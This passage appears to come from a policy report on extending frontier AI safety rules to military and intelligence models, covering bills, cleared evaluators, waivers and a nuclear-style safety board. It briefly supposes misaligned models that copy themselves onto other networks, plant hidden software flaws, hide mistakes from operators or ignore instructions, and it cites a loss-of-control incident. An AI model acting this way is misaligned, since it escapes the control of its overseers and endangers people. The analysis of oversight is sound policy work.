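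If an AI law had a clause like this one, a defence secretary could probably use it for commercial work only loosely connected to the armed forces. A Justice Department official defended the Gulf exemption by saying that "energy security is national security" (RTTNews, *Court Dismisses Challenge To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling*, 2026), and an official could easily say the same about a lead in AI.

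### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The pollution laws exempt national security more narrowly than AI rules in Europe and the United States do. An air base has to obey the Clean Water Act until a president signs an exemption, which ends within a year unless a president renews it. An intelligence agency's AI system is exempt from the Office of Management and Budget's safety practices from the start, and nobody has to sign anything or tell Congress. The pollution laws are therefore good evidence that Congress can apply civilian rules to the armed forces without crippling them.

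The environmental cases are weaker evidence that such rules would catch a misaligned model. People can measure pollution, sometimes without the polluter's help. In 1970, independent scientists sampled soil outside the Rocky Flats fence and found plutonium. A misaligned model on a classified network might leave no evidence that outsiders could examine. There are exceptions. Hugging Face detected the July 2026 attack on its own systems, and researchers can test the public version of a model that an agency also uses. But they can't test a model that only the agency has.

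The Energy Department knew about Y-12's missing mercury for years before the public did, and the Groom Lake workers couldn't use the evidence that existed. Both examples suggest that the right to inspect matters as much as the ability to measure, and AI evaluators would need that right even more.

Environmental law already lets officials take irreversible risks on national-security grounds. Government scientists estimate that about 50 Rice's whales remain, all in the Gulf, and found in 2025 that drilling without precautions could threaten the species' survival. Some other environmental damage can be repaired. The Energy Department finished the main cleanup of Rocky Flats in 2005 for about $7 billion, and much of the site is now a wildlife refuge, though the former industrial area remains closed to the public.

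Harm from a misaligned model could be easier or harder to undo than environmental contamination. If testers catch the problem early, the agency can delete the model, which is much cheaper than digging up contaminated soil. If the model has already copied itself to other networks, planted hidden flaws in software or helped choose the wrong targets, deleting the original won't be enough. A given military model may well never cause serious harm, whereas a plutonium plant was certain to produce dangerous waste. That uncertainty is a reason not to assume the worst about every exempt system, but it is a poor reason to delay testing, because cleanup may be impossible later.

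The one-year limit may also be too long for AI. A waste site changes slowly, so a president renewing an exemption after a year is usually considering much the same site. Under the Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying new models, an exemption granted for one model could cover several successors before renewal, including models that didn't exist when the president signed it.

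## Could frontier safety requirements apply to national-security AI?

Safety requirements for frontier AI could cover military and intelligence models without making secrets public. Congress already has a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons plants. The harder problems are finding enough testers with security clearances and getting agencies to act on the results. Five designs could help: duties that depend on a model's capability, cleared outside evaluators, waivers that expire, duties that stay with the developer after delivery, and an independent safety board. The 2026 American bills use parts of these designs, but mostly for commercial models.

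### Duties based on capability, with a classified reporting track

A law could cover every model above a certain level of training compute or measured ability, regardless of who builds it or for what purpose. The developer would file test results and incident reports for all its models, and send anything classified to a small office whose staff have security clearances. The safety requirements would then still apply to a model after an agency moved it onto an exempt network.

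The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft that two House members released in June 2026, would partly extend frontier safety requirements to national-security AI. It sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, as California did in SB 53. A large developer's safety plan would have to cover each of its frontier models, including any it built for the Pentagon.

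The draft defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California's law does. Loss of control over a model counts even if nobody is hurt, and the developer has 15 days to report it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face.

However, the draft repeats California's exclusion of risks from lawful federal activity. The exclusion doesn't limit the definition of an incident, so a developer would still have to report losing control of a model it had sold to the military. But the reporting rules provide for confidential reports, not classified ones, so the developer might have no lawful way to send classified details.

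The draft would probably also miss models that an agency trains itself, because a "frontier developer" must have more than $50 million in gross revenue. If an agency retrained a model it had bought, the seller wouldn't have to publish a new risk report, because the seller hadn't made the change.

Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced the part of the draft on audits and transparency reports as the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would stop states from adding their own requirements in these areas. In November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep laws that are more protective.

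Security officials could object that a reporting office would hold a list of the government's most secret models, which foreign spies would badly want. A columnist in Semafor also suggests that early knowledge of what new models can do may help the government attack and defend computer networks, which is a reason to keep its assessments private. But the office would need to know how a model behaved in tests, not which network it would be used to attack. There is also precedent for publishing only the threshold. According to Tech Policy Press, export-control rules have for decades included public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

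### Outside evaluators with security clearances

A reporting office mostly reads what developers and agencies choose to write down. Evaluators with security clearances could test a classified model themselves, including after an agency retrained it or connected it to new tools. Their tests would make up for the main weakness of existing auditors, who can often read the files but can't examine the model.

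The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency (NSA) test covered AI models. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 10 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Before a developer released a covered model, or put a heavily changed version of one into use, it would have to let the NSA examine the model and hand over details of how it was trained and what safety tests it had been through. The NSA would have 30 days for testing, or 60 with an extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment.

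NSA review would be a stronger check on commercial models than the voluntary testing that NSM-25 set up in 2024. It would check the military's own models less well, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department and has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. The reviews would look for models that can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so a model that hides its mistakes from its operators could still pass.

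Gottheimer doesn't think outside testing organisations can replace the government, because they lack capacity and clearances. The government can solve the shortage of clearances, since it decides who gets them. Obernolte and Trahan would rely on private auditors licensed by the Center, which would set their qualifications and could require some of them to hold clearances.

Anthropic has proposed its own bill, which also relies on outside evaluators. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), they would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent serious risk. Only the department could then try to halt the model, by asking a federal judge in Washington. It would have to show a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. An evaluator's discovery that a military planning model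 quietly ignored some of its instructions would not easily prove a danger of that size.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy outline from November, addresses security agencies more directly than any of these bills. It calls for a documented risk assessment and independent testing before anyone uses AI in high-risk military or intelligence missions. Federal examiners would also have full access to facilities and models at the leading AI companies and would work on site, as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants. Several agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Energy Department's laboratories, would publish a scale of hazard levels within six months. The scale would cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and each level would have its own required safeguards.

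The outline claims that AI has no equivalent of the safety reviews for new weapons. This is broadly right for planning assistants and other AI that isn't a weapon, but it overlooks the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The outline leaves open who would do the independent testing, and whether the examiners could keep testing a model after it moves from a company's offices onto a classified network.

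Staffing would be difficult under any of these proposals. Few people can examine a frontier model properly, AI companies pay them very well, and many are foreign nationals who can't easily get a clearance. Evaluators might also go easy on an agency they hoped to work for later. But many military systems run on the same few base models, so a fairly small team could test each base model once and then focus on what each agency had changed. Congress could protect the team's independence by funding it from a budget the agencies don't control.

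### Waivers that expire, with notice to Congress

Congress could also apply the safety requirements to security agencies by default and let a named official waive a requirement for a particular system. If a military unit needed a cyber agent within hours to stop an attack on the power grid, the official could waive the usual tests for 30 days and send the responsible congressional committees a classified explanation. The unit would then have to run the tests, stop using the agent or ask for a new waiver.

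An exclusion leaves no record of the tests agencies skip, so Congress can't count them. Congress already requires the Pentagon to report any waiver of the senior review for autonomous weapons, which suggests such reports are workable even for sensitive programmes.

Renewal could become a formality, as it seems to have with the yearly environmental exemption for Groom Lake. Congress could make a second waiver harder to get, for example by requiring an outside evaluator's findings with the request. It could also end a waiver whenever the agency replaced the model, because the official's reasons would have applied to the old one. Even if officials renewed every waiver without much thought, the committees would know how many untested models were in use.

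The American AI Security Act has nearly the opposite default. If the government doesn't finish a review in time, the developer may deploy the model. This protects companies from indefinite delays, but if the NSA had too few testers, dangerous models could go into use without anyone deciding that the risk was acceptable.

### Duties that stay with the developer

Under NSPM-11, a developer that finds a fault in a model the military depends on can't change the model without the government's approval. A law could at least keep the developer's duty to warn in force after delivery. The developer would have to tell the agency about a serious fault within, say, 24 hours and offer a corrected version. The agency would have to reply in writing by a deadline and tell the developer about faults its own staff found.

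The November outline would require defence contractors to disclose known risks, the limits of their tests and significant incidents to the government. A contractor that knowingly concealed serious risks or recklessly ignored warning signs could be liable for the resulting harm.

According to the outline, legal protections for military equipment can currently shield AI companies even from risks they should have anticipated. This presumably refers to the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A contractor can escape liability for a design fault if it meets three conditions:

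- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met those specifications.
- The contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

The last condition gives a company a good reason to disclose what it knows, but it may also discourage the company from looking for more.

Developers could fairly object that they can't take responsibility for a model they can't observe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now monitors its frontier models in most settings, partly by reading their written reasoning. OpenAI's staff normally couldn't do this for a model on an isolated classified network. The agency using the model could instead run the developer's monitoring software and let a few of the developer's cleared employees read the alerts. The developer would remain responsible for faults it could find in its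 own copies of the model.

Military officials may worry more about giving a supplier power over their systems. A duty to warn does not do that, but the AI Kill Switch Act might. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown.

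If the Act covered systems in military use, it could conflict with NSPM-11's limits on a company's ability to disable them. The Act would then prevail, because a statute overrides a presidential memorandum. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill might not have applied to the July attack, because it covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing.

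### A board like the one for nuclear weapons plants

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, after the Energy Department had spent years largely regulating its own weapons plants. The president appoints the board's five members with the Senate's consent. They must be experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three can belong to the same party.

By law, the energy secretary must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the plants, their staff and the information it needs. The board's staff hold security clearances, and some work permanently at the main sites. The board can hold hearings, subpoena witnesses and documents, and require the department to report on a safety problem.

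But the board can't fine anyone, write binding rules or close a plant. Its strongest tool is a formal recommendation to the energy secretary, who normally has 45 days to accept or reject it and must publish the reply. A secretary who finally rejects a recommendation has to explain the decision to Congress. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, the recommendation goes to the president, who decides what to do.

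Energy secretaries have accepted most of the board's recommendations, at least in part. In 2009, the board warned that a fire after an earthquake at Los Alamos's plutonium building could expose people nearby to more than a hundred times the department's guideline for radiation. The department accepted the recommendation and reduced the danger, but ten years later the board was still raising concerns about the building's safety systems. In 2011, the board found a flawed safety culture at a waste treatment plant under construction at Hanford, after an engineer complained that he had lost his post for raising technical problems.

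In 2017 the board's own chairman privately suggested abolishing it. The next year the Energy Department issued an order limiting which facilities and documents the board could see, and Congress responded in 2019 by strengthening the board's legal right of access. A president can also weaken the board by leaving seats empty until it has fewer than the three members it needs for a quorum.

A similar board for AI could inspect the models that military and intelligence agencies train, buy or run. Like an inspector general, it would have access to classified work, but it would also employ engineers who could test the models, and it wouldn't report to the head of the agency it inspects. Funding needn't be a great obstacle, since the nuclear board costs roughly $40 million a year and Obernolte and Trahan would authorise $100 million a year for the Center.

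An AI board could not rely on public pressure as the nuclear board can. A secretary who ignores a public warning about plutonium has to answer to the people who live near the plant, but a warning about a classified model would have to stay secret. Congress could compensate by having every recommendation sent to its committees, and by requiring the defence secretary to sign personally before anyone used a model the board had objected to.

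AI safety also has fewer settled standards than nuclear safety. Engineers can calculate how much radiation a damaged building would release, but evaluators have no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to deceive its operators. A board could start by checking simpler things, such as whether an agency ran the tests it promised and whether anyone monitored the model afterwards.

### Do the voluntary measures reach classified work?

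Voluntary measures cover some of the development behind classified models, but very little of what agencies do with them.

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Tam's *United States* lists it among the administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards. An auditor without clearances couldn't examine a company's classified projects, and a company's commitments don't require an agency that buys its model to test anything.

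Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making this compulsory, with "employee-like access" for the evaluators, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). That would be valuable while a company is training a base model. But most employees of an AI company can't see its classified projects, so evaluators with the same access wouldn't know how an agency had retrained the model or what the agency had connected it to.

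The incident practices that NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published in October are more specific. ExecutiveGov describes ten practices in five phases, from preparation to reporting. For example, developers should confirm that they have contained an agent before letting it resume work. A company training a model for an intelligence agency could follow the practices, and could probably report an incident to the NSA through a classified channel. But the practices are voluntary, and they are written for developers, not for agencies that run models.

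In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory, independent audits (ARI 2026). In classified work, such commitments also depend on what the agencies allow. CBS News reports that even in the government's voluntary reviews of commercial models, neither the administration nor the companies have to say who took part.

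One international measure that addresses the armed forces' own systems is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 countries have endorsed. The endorsing countries agreed that states should test military AI rigorously throughout its life and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. This comes close to a safety requirement for misaligned AI, but the declaration is not binding and does not provide for inspections.

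Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires countries that have joined the protocol to review new weapons during development, but only to decide whether using them would be lawful. The United States has not joined.

### What could Congress pass?

The annual defence authorization act is probably the most promising route, because it governs the Pentagon directly and Congress passes one every year. The act for fiscal year 2026 already orders the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models. The team has until June 2027 to produce a standard assessment framework, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A separate committee of senior officials must study more advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. The act therefore legally requires testing of military AI, although the testers work for the department that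 uses the models.

The table shows where each text stood in early December 2026.

| Text | Treatment of government or classified AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Covers developers, but excludes risks from lawful federal activity | Discussion draft; one part introduced as the FRONTIER Act |
| American AI Security Act | NSA reviews covered models before deployment | Before two House committees |
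| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies must be able to shut down systems they offer to others | Before a House committee |
| November framework | Independent testing for high-risk military and intelligence AI | Policy outline, not a bill |
| Defence act, fiscal year 2026 | Pentagon team assesses the department's AI models | Law since December 2025 |
| Defence act, fiscal year 2027 | Senate version requires reports on autonomous-weapons incidents and details of AI safety testing | Not yet law |

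Others want to add more to the 2027 act. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) calls for guardrails on safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. Vinh Nguyen, in his half of the assessment with Horowitz, wants Congress to write NSPM-11's assurance and accountability rules into defence and intelligence legislation and to pay for independent evaluation. Putting the rules into law would make it harder for a later president to rescind them, as Trump did with NSM-25.

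A separate AI law would be harder to pass. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that it would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and 67 there and 290 in the House to override a veto. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives from January. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

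A president can veto a defence act too, but Congress is more willing to override the veto, as it did within days when Trump vetoed the act for fiscal year 2021. Waiver notices and contractors' duty to disclose risks would fit most easily into such an act, because neither needs a new agency. A safety board would need members, money and several years to recruit staff, so Congress would have to start soon to have one ready for the models of 2030.
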